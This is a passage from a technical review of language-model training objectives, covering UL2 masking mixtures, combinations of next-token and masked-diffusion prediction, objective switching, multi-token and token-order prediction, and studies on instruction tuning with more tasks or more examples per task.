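Under the fixed budget, every model processed about the same amount of text, but the number of predictions varied. Mixed in equal shares, UL2's seven schemes hide 31% of the text on average, so the model made roughly twice as many predictions as one trained on T5's objective. More predictions can't be the whole explanation, because prefix prediction hides about half of the text on average and still gave the lowest fine-tuned SuperGLUE score in the table.

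### Why the headline gains are so large

Tay and colleagues report that UL2 outperformed the T5-like model by 43.6% and the GPT-like one by 76.1%. These figures are averages of relative gains, which become very large when the baseline is close to zero. On one-shot dialogue, UL2 improved on the T5-like model's score by 363%, but only from 1.4 to 6.6. After fine-tuning, all the models scored about 56 on the same task, so a model that scores 6.6 is still failing at it. Among the decoder-only models, a rise from 0.2 to 5.8 in describing tables counts as a gain of 2,800%.

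The researchers normalised the average so that each task would have equal weight. This helps, since a plain average of the nine gains over the T5-like model would be 91%. But the average is still dominated by the one-shot scores and the test of predicting ordinary text, on which UL2 gained 184%. The T5-like model is a poor baseline for that test because it was never trained to continue a text.

The fine-tuned scores are a better guide to the size of the effect. After fine-tuning, UL2 beat the T5-like model by 1.1 points on SuperGLUE, 0.8 on XSum and about 0.3 on each of the other two. Another problem with the 76.1% gain is that it compares an encoder-decoder model with a decoder-only model that has half as many parameters. With the same architecture, the gain over next-token prediction was the 45.7% mentioned above.

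### Long spans matter more than extra schemes

Tay and colleagues also varied the mixture of masking schemes, which gives the best evidence on the effects of the number and diversity of schemes. The table shows eight of their twelve variants. Each combination of span length and share of text hidden counts as one scheme, and sequential masking counts as another.

| Variant | Span lengths | Shares hidden | Sequential share | Schemes | SuperGLUE, fine-tuned | SuperGLUE, one-shot | XSum, one-shot |
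|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | none | 100% | 1 | 69.3 | 38.2 | 6.5 |
| C | 3, 8, 12 | 15%, 50% | 14% | 7 | 71.9 | 38.6 | 4.1 |
| D | 3, 8, 12, 32 | 15%, 50% | 11% | 9 | 71.0 | 42.7 | 10.6 |
| E | 3, 8, 32, 64 | 15%, 50% | 11% | 9 | 73.1 | 40.7 | 10.4 |
| F | 3, 8, 64 | 15%, 50% | 17% | 7 | 70.6 | 41.3 | 11.5 |
| H | 8, 64 | 15% | 25% | 3 | 72.5 | 39.2 | 10.9 |
| K | 3, 8, 12 | 15%, 50% | 0 | 6 | 73.7 | 39.3 | 2.6 |
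| L | 3, 8, 64 | 15%, 50% | 0 | 6 | 70.1 | 38.0 | 7.3 |

Variants C and F both have seven schemes and hide the same shares of text, so they make about the same number of predictions. The main difference is that F has spans of 64 tokens where C has spans of 12. With the longer spans, the one-shot summarisation score rose from 4.1 to 11.5, while the fine-tuned SuperGLUE score fell from 71.9 to 70.6. K and L repeat the comparison without sequential masking, and the scores moved in the same directions.

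The number of schemes explains very little of the variation in these scores. Variant H has only three schemes and scored 10.9 on one-shot summarisation, more than either variant with nine and far more than C with seven. Tay and colleagues say that H generally performs poorly, but it scored only 0.6 points lower than F on summarisation and 1.9 points higher on fine-tuned SuperGLUE. It was weaker on one-shot SuperGLUE, where it scored 2.1 points lower than F.

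The long spans may have helped by making the mixture more diverse, since spans of 3 to 64 tokens cover a wider range than spans of 3 to 12. They may also have helped by making pretraining more like summarisation, which requires several connected sentences or at least one long one. A mixture containing only long spans, with the same amount of sequential masking, would help separate the two explanations. H comes close, but it still has spans of 8 tokens.

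Similarity explains one result less easily. On one-shot summarisation, sequential masking alone (A) scored 6.5, and the mixture with long spans but no sequential masking (L) scored 7.3. F, which combines them, scored 11.5 with the same amount of text. Sequential masking and long spans each seem to have contributed something that the other lacked, much as the four tasks of Chen and colleagues did better together than separately.

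The small differences in the table are weak evidence. F uses the same span lengths and masking rates as UL2 in the main comparison and has identical one-shot scores, but its fine-tuned SuperGLUE score is 70.6, compared with 73.1 for UL2. If the same recipe can produce scores 2.5 points apart, the 1.3-point drop from C to F could easily be noise. The 7.4-point gain on summarisation is much less likely to be noise.

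In a later experiment, even a longer list of objectives was not enough without the right proportions. Blouir, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Birdie*, trained state space models, which compress everything they have read into a fixed-size memory and therefore struggle to look things up. The models had 1.4 billion parameters and had to find up to 32 phone numbers in a directory of 750 to 800 entries. Neither UL2's mixture nor a fixed mixture of eight objectives produced this ability, although one of the eight trained the models to find a passage from its first and last words, which is close to looking up a number. Performance improved greatly when a program adjusted the proportions of the same objectives during training.

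The comparison is a little unfair to the fixed mixture, because Blouir and colleagues had chosen its shares using other benchmarks. The result also does not carry over directly to ordinary language models. Transformers, the architecture behind GPT-3 and T5, did well at the phone task with next-token prediction alone. Before instruction tuning, they averaged 38.5 on 21 general tasks with the adjusted mixture and 39.9 with next-token prediction.

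### Larger models

Tay and colleagues next trained a UL2 model with about 1 billion parameters on 0.5 trillion tokens, alongside a comparable T5-like model.

| Task | T5-like, fine-tuned | UL2, fine-tuned | T5-like, one-shot | UL2, one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 84.7 | 83.3 | 29.4 | 45.4 |
| XSum | 35.6 | 35.9 | 7.8 | 11.1 |
| Dialogue | 56.0 | 56.5 | 2.1 | 9.6 |
| Tables | 62.1 | 62.6 | 1.4 | 7.8 |

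UL2 led on seven of the eight scores but trailed by 1.4 points on fine-tuned SuperGLUE, where it had led by 1.1 at the smaller size. SuperGLUE mostly requires short answers about a given text, so a model trained only to fill short gaps may be better prepared for it.

The one-shot scores look unreliable as a measure of ability. When the models had three times the parameters and about fifteen times the data, UL2's summarisation score fell slightly, from 11.5 to 11.1, and the T5-like model's SuperGLUE score fell by 9 points. The GPT-like baseline, now with 0.5 billion parameters, was probably not a strong one, since its fine-tuned SuperGLUE score rose only from 62.2 to 62.3 despite the extra training.

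The researchers also trained a 20-billion-parameter UL2 model on 1 trillion tokens. It scored 65.2 on zero-shot SuperGLUE using the best checkpoint for each task, against 61.2 for the much larger GPT-3. This is weak evidence about the effect of diversity, because there was no single-objective model of the same size and trained on the same data to compare it with.

*Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (Tay, Wei and colleagues, 2022) took PaLM, a Google model with up to 540 billion parameters trained by next-token prediction, and briefly continued its training with a UL2 mixture. The researchers began with all seven schemes but later found that a mixture of three worked well: 50% sequential, 25% extreme and 25% regular. They called the resulting model U-PaLM.

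The extra training for the largest model used 1.3 billion tokens of PaLM's existing data and increased total computation by 0.16%. U-PaLM then beat PaLM on 21 of 26 language tasks. The researchers also applied the same extra training to a checkpoint from partway through PaLM's training, which then roughly matched the finished PaLM with less than half the total computation. On a separate set of harder tasks, most scores rose. Sarcasm detection, for example, improved from 69.1 to 86.1, but one test of logical sequences fell from 92.3 to 86.5.

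Such a large effect from so little training suggests that the new objectives mainly helped the model use skills it already had, rather than teaching it new ones. It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the mixture, because the researchers also changed the model's attention so that it could read the input in both directions. A control model with the new attention and only prefix prediction would have shown what the other two schemes added.

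### One objective at a time

In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied the same choice without mixing objectives. They trained six combinations of architecture and objective on 168 billion tokens each. The decoder-only models had 4.8 billion parameters and the encoder-decoders 11 billion, both far larger than the models in UL2's main comparison. They tested the models zero-shot, both right after pretraining and after instruction tuning.

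Right after pretraining, the ordinary next-token model did best, averaging 44.2% on a collection of benchmarks where guessing scores about 33%. A decoder-only model trained on prefix prediction scored 43.5%, and an encoder-decoder 39.9%. The researchers left masked prediction out of this test because it does not produce a model that can respond to prompts. After instruction tuning, the order reversed, and the encoder-decoder trained on masked prediction came first.

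The first result conflicts with the advice of Tay and colleagues, who found that the GPT-like setup performed worst and recommended at least switching to prefix prediction. Their models were about thirty times smaller, which may explain the difference. The second result is hard to explain by the amount of training signal, because for the same text, masked prediction computed a loss on only 18% of the tokens, while next-token prediction computed it on all of them.

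Another experiment is directly relevant to variety because it trained a model on two objectives in sequence. Wang and colleagues trained one model on next-token prediction for 219 billion tokens. They trained another the same way for 168 billion tokens, then switched it to masked prediction, with two-way attention on the input, for the remaining 51 billion. After the same instruction tuning, the model trained on both objectives was clearly better. Changing only the attention during instruction tuning made no meaningful difference, so the objective probably mattered.

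This result shows that adding an objective helped at a fixed budget, but not necessarily that variety did. The two-objective model performed about as well as a decoder-only model trained on masked prediction alone for 168 billion tokens. The benefit may therefore have come from including the objective that suits later fine-tuning, with next-token prediction serving mainly as a head start. After switching from next-token to masked prediction, the model reached a given masked-prediction loss with 30% of the tokens that a new model needed. For the opposite switch, the figure was 63%.

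### Use since 2022

Google's PaLM 2 (2023) is probably the largest model publicly known to have used such a mixture. *Universal Self-Adaptive Prompting* (2023) describes PaLM 2's training objectives as "UL2-like". Yi Tay, UL2's lead author, also guesses that PaLM 2 is the largest publicly known example in an undated essay, *What happened to BERT & T5?*. He argues that masking is too weak as the only objective, partly because the model learns from so few of the tokens it reads, but that it usually helps as a supplement to next-token prediction. He adds that many code models, and some general ones, still include masking.

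Recent direct comparisons come from smaller models. Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*, converted Google's decoder-only Gemma 2 models into encoder-decoders and continued their pretraining with either UL2 or prefix prediction. UL2 was slightly better on SuperGLUE at most sizes. Prefix prediction was mostly better for generating text. After instruction tuning, the model with 2 billion parameters in each half averaged 46.4 with prefix prediction and 42.4 with UL2. But only the prefix models were also trained with distillation, learning from the probabilities that a stronger model gives to each word.

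In *T5Gemma 2*, Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025) removed that imbalance by using distillation with both objectives. UL2 then led by 0.4 points (30.5 against 30.1) with 270 million parameters in each of the encoder and decoder, and by 1.4 points (40.2 against 38.8) with 1 billion in each. For the released models, the largest of which has 4 billion in each, they chose UL2 without distillation and trained on about 2 trillion tokens. Their version of UL2 has five masking schemes for text.

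UL2's masking is also used in diffusion language models, which generate text by refining many positions instead of writing from left to right. *TESS 2* (2025) describes one trained with a random choice among three masking schemes inspired by UL2. *Leveraging Pretrained Language Models as Energy Functions for Glauber Dynamics Text Diffusion* (2026) starts from UL2 models because they can both continue a text and fill gaps in it.

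Decoder-only designs are now standard for general-purpose models. Mixtures like UL2 are still in use, and recent evidence shows small gains in models with up to about 1 billion parameters each in the encoder and the decoder. It is unclear whether any of the largest models of 2026 rely on such mixtures, because developers often disclose little about their training objectives.

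## Combining next-token and masked prediction

UL2 mixes several masking schemes and leaves out plain next-token prediction. More recent experiments keep next-token prediction and add one other objective. With only two objectives, researchers can vary the share of each in small steps and more easily tell where a gain comes from.

In the most systematic of these experiments, Samuel and Charpentier (2025, *Dual-Objective Language Models*) trained 50 models with 470 million parameters each. They varied the mixture of next-token prediction and masked diffusion, and how many times they repeated the training text.

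### Masked diffusion and the combined loss

Masked diffusion is masked-word prediction in which the share of hidden tokens keeps changing. For each text, the training program draws a random number t between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability t. The share can therefore be anything from almost none to almost all, instead of BERT's fixed 15%. The loss is:

L_masked = average over t of (1/t) × (sum of the losses on the hidden tokens)

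The factor 1/t compensates for the varying number of predictions. In a 1,000-token text, t = 0.1 hides about 100 tokens, each weighted by 10, while t = 0.5 hides about 500, each weighted by 2. The total weight is about 1,000 in both cases, as in next-token prediction.

The combined loss is a weighted sum:

loss = α × L_next + (1 − α) × L_masked

Training uses only next-token prediction at α = 1 and only masked diffusion at α = 0. Both objectives train the same weights. Samuel and Charpentier split each training run across 256 processors and gave each processor one of the two objectives, so α is also the share of the text used for next-token prediction. At α = 63/64, four of the 256 processors use masked diffusion.

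According to an erratum, the original training code counted the next-token loss twice. The values of α below therefore give the correct split of the text but understate the weight of next-token prediction. At α = 1/8, for example, its real weight was 2/9.

### The gain grows as text runs short

Every model trained on 32 billion tokens in total, but the amount of unique text varied. With 32 repetitions, a model trained on the same 1 billion tokens 32 times. Samuel and Charpentier tested the models zero-shot on nine multiple-choice benchmarks, taking the answer the model gave the highest probability. They rescaled the scores so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result 100.

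| Repetitions | Different tokens | α of the best mixture | Average, best mixture | Average, next-token alone | Benchmarks on which the mixture led |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 billion | 63/64 | 26.9 | 26.1 | 5 of 9 |
| 32 | 1 billion | 3/4 | 23.9 | 22.0 | 7 of 9 |
| 128 | 0.25 billion | 1/8 | 19.1 | 9.4 | 9 of 9 |

The proposed explanation is that masked diffusion limits overfitting, which is when a model keeps improving on its training text while getting worse on text it has not seen. Next-token training uses the same predictions every time a passage is repeated, so the model can lower its loss by memorising the passage. Masked diffusion hides different tokens on each pass, which makes memorising much harder, but it learns slowly. A model trained on both objectives can learn quickly from next-token prediction and still benefit somewhat from later passes.

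The best mixtures fit this account. Multiplying α by the number of repetitions gives the number of passes over the text that used next-token prediction. The best mixture had 24 such passes at 32 repetitions and 16 at 128. Models overfitted above about 32 such passes and learned too little below about 8. When text is scarce, Samuel and Charpentier recommend about 16 next-token passes, with masked diffusion for the rest of training. When text is plentiful, they recommend using masked diffusion for only about 1/64 of training.

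The 9.7-point gap at 128 repetitions probably overstates the benefit, because the next-token model kept training long after more repetitions had begun to make it worse. A developer would normally stop once the loss on unseen text started to rise, so a fairer comparison would use the next-token model from the point in training where it performed best.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, made that comparison on a smaller scale. (This is a different group from the Chen team of 2022.) Their model had 150 million parameters and read 75 million tokens up to 100 times or more. With ordinary next-token training, its loss on unseen text reached its lowest point, 4.015, at the sixteenth reading. The researchers then kept next-token training but altered the examples in various ways:

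| Change to the training examples | Lowest loss on unseen text | Reading at which it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Blank out 15% of the input tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
| Replace 15% of the input tokens with random ones | 3.841 | 28 |
| Reverse half of the texts | 3.910 | 32 |
| Predict a token up to five places ahead, usually the next one | 3.870 | 60 |
| The same, with all five distances equally likely | 4.016 | 32 |
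| Move a middle passage to the end in half of the texts | 3.947 | 16 |

The best combination used a low rate of random tokens, reversed texts and predictions further ahead, and reduced the loss to 3.805. The model typically gave the correct next token a probability about 23% higher than the baseline did at its best, so the combination helps even if the developer stops training the baseline at that point.

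These results also suggest that masked prediction is not special in this respect. Several changes that kept altering the prediction problem had a similar effect, and random tokens worked better than blanks. This supports the fairly modest view that the second objective helps a model get more out of limited text, but gives weaker support to the idea that training on varied objectives builds more general skills.

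The researchers conclude that a change helps only if it keeps training close to ordinary left-to-right prediction. This would be a case where similarity to the target matters, but their table has exceptions. For example, reading a text backwards worked better than moving one passage to the end, though it does not seem much closer to ordinary reading.

### Does mixing always help?

Samuel and Charpentier write that combining the two objectives "should always be better" than using either alone. Their results support this when the training data is repeated many times, but the evidence is weak when it isn't repeated. In that case, next-token training alone did better on four of the nine benchmarks: two sets of school science questions, one on choosing a plausible continuation and one on everyday social situations. More than half of the mixture's 0.8-point overall lead came from one benchmark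 of 500 questions, where it answered about 15 more correctly.

The mixture in the table was also chosen from several using the same scores that the table reports, while next-token training had only one entry. The researchers call the differences between α = 15/16 and α = 1 negligible at 16 repetitions or fewer. A safer conclusion is that a small share of masked diffusion does little or no harm to the average score when text is plentiful.

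A better argument for mixing in that situation is that it gives the model abilities that next-token training does not. The mixed models could read a prompt in both directions and then score an answer from left to right, although they were never trained to combine the two. Reading the prompt in both directions raised the average score from 26.9 to 27.9 without repetition, and from 19.1 to 20.5 at 128 repetitions. Next-token training also transferred to masked prediction. When the researchers scored answers by having the model fill in hidden parts, the best mixture at 32 repetitions averaged 25.3, against 21.4 for masked diffusion alone.

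All 50 models were the same size, so the extrapolation to larger models is untested. Samuel and Charpentier argue that the best α should not change, because earlier studies found that overfitting does not depend on model size. They also expect the benefit to grow, because a larger model has more room for both kinds of prediction.

Neither reason is very strong. A larger model has more capacity to memorise a fixed text, so one might expect it to overfit after fewer next-token passes over that text, regardless of what the earlier studies found at their sizes. The extra capacity would reduce the harm from mixing the objectives, but mixing would still not help where there is little overfitting to prevent. Settling the question would require comparing several values of α at a much larger model size.

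Developers have meanwhile trained larger models on both objectives. The recipe in *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026) starts with next-token prediction alone and later switches to a weighted sum of the two losses. Sinev, Koziev and Leshchuk (2026), in *Zarya*, trained models with up to 4 billion parameters, and combined the objectives partly because masked diffusion lets a model write several tokens at once. Generating text faster is a good enough reason to combine them even if scores do not improve.

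### One objective after the other

A model can also be trained on one objective and then the other. In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) studied this for encoders, which read a whole text in both directions and are used for classification and search rather than writing. They trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters. In the main comparison, they trained models with 610 million parameters for 42,000 steps each, or about 100 billion tokens, and varied how many of those steps used next-token prediction before the switch to masked prediction. They fine-tuned every model before testing it.

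| Share of steps on next-token prediction | Classifying texts | Labelling names in a text | Answering questions | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.0 | 92.2 | 62.8 | 79.6 |
| 25% | 87.9 | 93.1 | 67.8 | 79.9 |
| 50% | 87.6 | 92.9 | 59.5 | 79.7 |
| 75% | 87.1 | 92.9 | 61.4 | 79.8 |
| 100% | 83.6 | 92.7 | 42.1 | 76.2 |

Starting with 25% next-token prediction gave the best score in every column. Almost four-fifths of the 5-point gain in question answering came from one unstable dataset, on which the masked-only model's score was uncertain by about 5 points either way. The gains on the other two question-answering datasets were 1.4 and 1.7 points.

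The masked-only model, which hid 40% of the tokens, was also not the strongest available. Another of the same size that hid 20% scored 87.6 on classification, 92.8 on labelling and 65.0 on question answering. Compared with the best masked-only model for each task type, starting with next-token prediction gains 2.8 points on question answering and about 0.3 points on the others.

Next-token prediction gives the model more practice per text than masked prediction, since the model predicts every token instead of 40% of them, but it does not reveal anything that masked prediction hides. The extra practice helps most early in training. With a budget of 12,000 steps, the same 25% share raised the search score by 5.0 points, but at 22,000 steps that gain had disappeared. For search, then, next-token prediction seems to give an early advantage that masked training later matches, much as it did in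 the experiment by Wang and colleagues. Question answering does not fit this pattern, because its gain grew with the budget.

In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) took encoders already trained on masked prediction, switched them to next-token prediction on biomedical text, then returned to masked prediction for 10% as much training. The comparison models used masked prediction throughout, with the same text and computation. Switching to next-token prediction and back raised the average score on eight French biomedical tasks by 2.8 points for a model with 150 million parameters and by 1.2 for one with 350 million. On eleven English tasks, the gains were 0.3 to 0.8 points.

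To locate the benefit, the researchers repeated the French experiment but kept some of the network's layers (its successive processing stages) fixed during the detour. Fixing the first 8 of 22 layers cut the average from 61.6 to 59.3, close to the masked-only model's 58.9. Fixing the next seven lowered it only to 61.2. The detour therefore seems to work by changing how the model first processes words, and these changes lasted after the return to masked prediction.

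Touchent and de la Clergerie think the French gain was larger because the French starting model had seen no biomedical text, while the English one probably had. This is plausible, but the tasks and training texts also differed between the languages. The amount of practice may again explain much of the effect, since the masked-only models predicted only 30% of the tokens in the main phase. Training a masked-only model on about three times as much text would test this. In English, increasing training from 10 to 50 billion tokens reduced the smaller model's gain from 0.5 to 0.3 points, as expected if the gain came from more practice.

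Switching objectives late in training can also fail. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models on up to 2 trillion tokens of the same text, one with masked and one with next-token prediction, and then trained each on a further 50 billion tokens with the other objective. The converted models did not catch up with models that had used that objective from the start. On a natural language inference test, an encoder with 400 million parameters scored 91.3, while a next-token model with 1 billion parameters scored 89.0 after retraining with masked prediction. On tasks suited to text generation, a next-token model with 400 million parameters averaged 53.1, while a converted encoder of the same size averaged 49.1.

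The conflict with Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' results is smaller than it seems. In the Weller experiment, the second objective made up about 2.5% of the training. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues gave a finished next-token model 2,000 masked steps, about 5% of its total, it also lagged far behind. It scored 47.9 on question answering, against 62.8 for the original masked-only model. After 12,000 masked steps, or about 28 billion tokens, it reached 63.2. Since 50 billion tokens were not enough in the Weller experiment, the number of tokens cannot be all that matters. A model may become harder to convert the longer it has trained on its first objective.

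### Looking further ahead

Masked prediction adds the words to the right of a gap to the model's input. Other objectives change only the target. In multi-token prediction, for example, the model predicts several upcoming tokens at once, so after "The early bird catches" it predicts both "the" and "worm". DeepSeek used a version of this to train its V3 model.

In principle, this adds nothing to next-token prediction, because the probability of a token two places ahead follows from two ordinary predictions:

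P(second token) = sum over every possible first token of P(first token) × P(second token, given the first)

A perfect next-token model could already predict several tokens ahead. Multi-token prediction is therefore a harder version of the same task, and any benefit must come from what the model learns because of the added difficulty.

*Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji, 2026) reports that in the original 2024 experiments, only models above roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters improved at programming, while smaller models got worse. Predicting four tokens also worked better than predicting eight. Zuhri and colleagues suspect that predicting the exact tokens so far ahead is too hard to help with training.

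The alternative, token order prediction, trains the model to predict only which tokens will appear soonest. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the target scores are higher for tokens that appear sooner. It therefore gets some credit for giving "worm" a high score when the word is coming up, even if it cannot predict its exact position. Developers add this objective to the ordinary next-token loss and remove the extra output after training.

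Zuhri and colleagues trained models of three sizes on 52 billion tokens (the smallest) or 104 billion, and tested them zero-shot on nine benchmarks. These are plain averages of the nine scores:

| Parameters | Next-token alone | With multi-token prediction | With token order prediction | Multi-token beat next-token alone | Token order beat next-token alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million | 36.2 | 36.1 | 37.0 | 4 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
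| 1.8 billion | 44.6 | 44.9 | 46.5 | 4 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| 7 billion | 50.0 | 49.2 | 51.4 | 2 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

Token order prediction improved the average score at every model size, although one benchmark of trivia questions accounted for about half of the gain at 7 billion parameters. After further training on mathematics, the larger model with token order prediction did better than the one with next-token training alone on school word problems (55.6 against 53.5) but worse on harder competition problems (20.4 against 21.7). The results for programming were also mixed.

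The comparison puts multi-token prediction at a disadvantage. Its extra outputs need their own layers, so the researchers removed three layers from the shared part of the network to keep parameter counts equal. The model that makes the next-token predictions is therefore shallower than the models it is compared with. Removing layers follows the original method and reflects a real drawback of multi-token prediction, but it means the low scores do not show that the objective itself is harmful.

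An artificial task gives clearer evidence that looking ahead can change what a model learns. The model receives a graph in which several paths branch from one starting point, and must write out the path to a given goal. Only the first step is difficult, because choosing it requires following the paths to their ends. With five paths of length five, models trained with next-token prediction solved 0.1% of the test cases, those trained with four-token multi-token prediction solved 19.5%, about what guessing the first step would give, and those trained with token order prediction solved all of them. The added objective supplied no new information, since every model's training data included the correct paths, but it made the model learn something from those examples that next-token training had not taught it.

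Training on an easier target can help even if the model drops it later. In *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (Peng, Gigant and Quesnelle, 2026), models first read text in averaged groups of tokens and predicted which tokens the next group contained, regardless of order. They then switched to ordinary next-token training. With 3 billion parameters and the same amount of computation, this lowered the final loss from 2.808 to 2.676. But reading in groups also let the model process 105 billion tokens instead of 42 billion. Ordinary training on 105 billion tokens reached a loss of 2.640, using two and a half times as much computation. Peng and colleagues therefore also tested the easier target without grouped reading, so that the model saw no extra text. This still beat ordinary training, but by less than the full method did.

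## Instruction tuning: more tasks or more examples per task

The experiments so far compared at most 14 objectives, and a program can build nearly all of them from plain text. For instruction tuning, researchers have collected well over a thousand human-labelled tasks, so they can vary the number of tasks over a far wider range and separately vary the number of examples per task.

A developer who can pay for 50,000 more labelled examples has to choose between tasks already in the mixture and new ones. The common advice is to add tasks. It comes largely from four studies published between 2021 and 2023, which support it fairly well for models that will face unfamiliar tasks. The studies are less clear on whether the benefit comes from the number of tasks or from particular tasks among them.

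### Adding whole types of task

Wei and colleagues ran an early test with FLAN, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. They held out three clusters of tasks: natural language inference, commonsense reasoning, and factual questions that the model must answer from memory. They tuned the model on one to seven other clusters, adding the clusters with the most tasks first. Adding sentiment analysis made almost no difference, but every other addition raised the average zero-shot score on the held-out clusters, and the score was still rising at seven clusters.

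Wei and colleagues trained each model for 30,000 steps, so longer training probably doesn't explain the rise. But each added cluster was a whole type of task, so the number of tasks and their diversity grew together. They also added the clusters in only one order. Sentiment analysis may have added little because it has little in common with the test clusters, or because earlier clusters had already taught the model what it could teach. They acknowledge that the experiment cannot show which cluster helped which target.

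Two of their other results limit this advice. On seven reasoning tasks framed as finishing a sentence or paragraph, FLAN beat the untuned model on only three, presumably because next-token prediction had already prepared the model for that format. Scores on held-out tasks were also much lower when the researchers left the instructions out of the training examples, so training on many tasks was not enough without a description of each one.

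Instruction tuning raised scores on held-out tasks for models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but lowered them for models with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning roughly 40 tasks used up the smaller models' capacity. Later results cast doubt on this explanation, because T5 models with 3 billion parameters or fewer kept improving as researchers added hundreds of tasks.

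### Is it better to choose the tasks by hand?

In *ExT5*, Aribandi, Tay and colleagues (2021) compared careful task selection with collecting as many tasks as possible. They mixed 107 supervised tasks, with 18 million labelled examples in total, into T5's pretraining alongside its usual gap-filling objective, then fine-tuned the model on each target task. The study is related to instruction tuning but isn't an example of it, because instruction tuning takes place after pretraining.

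To find out which tasks help each other, the researchers first fine-tuned models on pairs of task families, such as summarisation and dialogue, for 200,000 steps, with half of the training on each family. On 21 of the 56 combinations of source and target, the paired model did worse on the target than a model trained on the target alone for 100,000 steps, which had the same amount of target training. On 38 of the 56, it did worse than a model trained on the target alone for 200,000 steps. In the 17 combinations where it did worse only than the second model, adding the source did not harm the target, but using the same computation to train on the target alone would have helped more.

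Aribandi and colleagues then used only the 48 tasks from the four families that had helped the others most in pretraining. They compared this set with random sets of tasks and with the full collection.

| Supervised tasks in pretraining | Number | SuperGLUE, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 76.1 |
| Chosen from the pairwise results | 48 | 76.4 |
| Random | 55 | 77.0 |
| All | 107 | 79.9 |

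Adding the chosen tasks was hardly better than adding none. The researchers conclude that adding varied tasks at random generally works better than a resource-intensive search for the best set.

The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the full collection includes SuperGLUE's own tasks. A random half of the collection would contain about half of them, and the chosen set left out the reading comprehension family, which includes BoolQ. The larger mixture may have scored higher partly because it trained the model on more of the target tasks. That can't be the whole explanation, since in a separate run without the SuperGLUE tasks, the supervised mixture still helped a larger model learn faster than ordinary pretraining. Scores also rose clearly with the number of tasks only when each training step used a large batch of 512 examples, and the trend was weaker with batches of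 128.

The chosen set's failure also does not show that selection is useless. Aribandi and colleagues ranked task families by their average effect on the others during fine-tuning, then used the ranking to choose pretraining tasks and tested the result on SuperGLUE. They say that a search aimed at SuperGLUE would look different.

### Sixty-four examples per task

The clearest comparison of adding tasks with adding examples per task is in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, by Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), a different group from the Wang teams behind SuperGLUE and the 2022 comparison of pretraining objectives. Their collection has 1,616 tasks of 76 types, and each task has a written definition and a few solved examples. They trained on up to 757 English tasks and tested on 119 others, all from types they had excluded from training. They also removed any training task built from the same dataset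 as a test task.

Two experiments with a 3-billion-parameter T5 model separately varied the number of randomly chosen training tasks and the number of examples per task. The score on unseen tasks kept rising as tasks were added, up to 757 tasks, but adding examples stopped helping at 64 per task.

The gain from tasks was roughly logarithmic:

score ≈ a + c × log₂(number of tasks)

The model scored 48.4 on ROUGE-L with 128 tasks. In a comparison of prompt formats in the same study, a model of that size scored 54.3, presumably after training on all 757 tasks. That is a gain of 5.9 points over about 2.6 doublings of the task count, or roughly 2.3 points per doubling. At that rate, new tasks have diminishing returns too, since one more task adds about 0.03 points when the model has 128 and about 0.004 when it has 757.

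Adding examples of a known task stops improving transfer much sooner than adding new tasks does. Suppose one task is to label film reviews as positive or negative. The first few dozen reviews teach the model to read the definition, find the opinion and answer with a single label. The next few thousand teach it finer points, such as recognising faint praise, which improve its labelling of reviews but do little for a target task such as rewriting a question. A new task may require something that no earlier task did, but this is not guaranteed, which may be why the average gain per task is so small.

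These two curves also help separate the effect of more tasks from the effect of more data, which usually increase together. Both experiments added data, but beyond 64 examples per task only the additional tasks raised the score, so the number of examples is a poor explanation for the gain. Wang and colleagues do not report a comparison at a fixed total number of examples, but the curves allow an estimate. With 64 examples for each of 757 tasks (48,448 in total), the score should be about 54. Spreading the same total over 128 tasks gives each about 378 examples, but the score should stay near 48, assuming that the benefit of more examples levels off at the same point with fewer tasks.

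As a random subset of training tasks grows, it becomes more varied and also more likely to include a task that helps because it resembles a test task. The experiment does not separate these two effects. Excluding the test task types from training reduces this problem but does not remove it.

More tasks could also substitute for a larger model. T5-large scored 48.0 when trained on 757 tasks, almost the same as the 3-billion-parameter model trained on 128, with about a quarter as many parameters. Using more tasks and a smaller model might be worthwhile when collecting tasks costs less than running a large model.

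Format still mattered at this scale. T0, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion parameters, scored 32.3 on the unseen tasks, against 30.2 for an untuned T5 of the same size. Wang and colleagues' own model of that size scored 62.0. They suspect that T0 did badly because its training prompts had a very different style. Similarly, the SuperGLUE gain in the 2022 study of four self-supervised tasks disappeared when the prompts changed.

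### Trained tasks peak early, new tasks keep improving

Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, combined FLAN, Super-NaturalInstructions and several other sources into a set of more than 1,800 tasks. They tuned T5 models of five sizes on random subsets of 8, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,873 tasks. Every subset included the same eight tasks, which they used to measure performance on trained tasks. They measured held-out performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

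On the eight trained tasks, scores peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, although larger models peaked later and declined less. On MMLU, scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tasks, and every model except the smallest did best with the full set.

A limited training budget would explain both curves. In the smallest subset, the model trains only on the eight test tasks, while in the largest they make up 0.4% of the tasks. Up to about 200 tasks, training on related tasks seems to help more than the reduced training on the test tasks hurts. The model never trains on held-out tasks, so they can keep benefiting as more tasks are added. A developer who knows in advance which tasks the model will perform should therefore stop adding others much earlier than one who does not.

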